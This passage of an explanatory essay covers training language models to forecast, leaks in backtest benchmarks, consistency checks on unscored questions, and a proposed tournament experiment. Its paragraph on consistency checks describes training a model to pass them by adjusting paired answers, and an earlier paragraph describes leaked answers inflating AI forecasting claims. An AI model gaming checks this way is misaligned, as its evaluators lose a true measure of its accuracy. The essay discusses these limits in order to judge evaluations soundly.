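Two studies from 2025 suggest that this training works. Benjamin Turtel and colleagues used reinforcement learning on resolved questions, many from the prediction market Polymarket, to train a 14-billion-parameter model. On later questions it was about as accurate as OpenAI's much larger o1, and its probabilities matched actual frequencies better. Nikhil Chandak and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on questions they generated from news articles. Its confidence also became more accurate on standard benchmarks unrelated to forecasting, so something it learned on the scored questions carried over.

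Researchers can also test such models on past events they were not trained on. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) poses questions as of an earlier date and allows only information from before then. One question, dated 1 July 2026, is whether the first estimate of UK second-quarter growth would exceed 0.6%. Such tests give quick results on consequential events, but a single later article in the search results can reveal the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several claims that AI has matched superforecasters because they rest on tests of this kind, many of which have acknowledged leaks.

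### Checking answers that nobody scores

Some forecasting errors can be detected before the outcome is known. In 2024 Daniel Paleka and colleagues published a set of consistency checks that compare a model's answers to logically related questions. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

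If a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the two Brier scores add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whatever happens, compared with 0.50 for forecasting 50% on both. The forecaster is certain to have lost 0.02 points, even if the question is about 2100 and nobody will ever score it. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency in a similar way, by how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against the forecaster.

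In one study, models with more consistent answers also tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved. Chandak and colleagues rewarded their model only for its individual forecasts, but its answers also became more consistent after training. Both results suggest that skill on scored questions extends to some unscored ones.

Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that gives 1% to a catastrophe and 99% to its absence passes the first check, and so does one that gives 30% and 70%. Developers who know the checks can also train a model to pass them, for instance by asking it both versions of a question and adjusting the answers until they add up to 100%. The checks would then be part of the scored subset, and passing them would be weaker evidence about the model's other answers.

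### What tournaments leave untested

None of these tournaments randomised whether entrants knew the questions in advance, and no experiment elsewhere seems to have done so. The nearest, in *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), randomised whether people believed they had chosen their questions. All 307 participants ranked 25 questions and then forecast their own top three. Half knew these were their choices, while the other half were told a computer had picked them at random. The two groups were equally accurate and equally motivated. In a second study, people chose from menus of different sizes, and the researchers again found no effect on accuracy.

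Both studies test the effect of choosing questions rather than of being told them in advance, since all participants saw the questions before forecasting. The participants were also novices who made three forecasts in one sitting, so they had little opportunity to specialise.

Tournament records show that some people forecast better than others on scored questions, and that this advantage lasts for years and covers many subjects. They can't show what those people would have learned without knowing the questions, because everybody knew them. The records also contain no forecasts on events that organisers never asked about. Forecasters who worked hard on a Greek debt question may have neglected Portugal, or may have learned things about the eurozone that applied to both.

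An organiser could test how knowing which questions will be scored affects what entrants learn by giving them all the same 100 topics and telling a random half of the entrants which 20 will count. After a few weeks of research, the organiser would announce that all 100 now count and collect every forecast within the hour. Entrants would then have a reason to answer every question honestly but no time to learn anything new, so a difference in accuracy between the two groups on the other 80 topics would show how much knowing the 20 had reduced learning about the rest.
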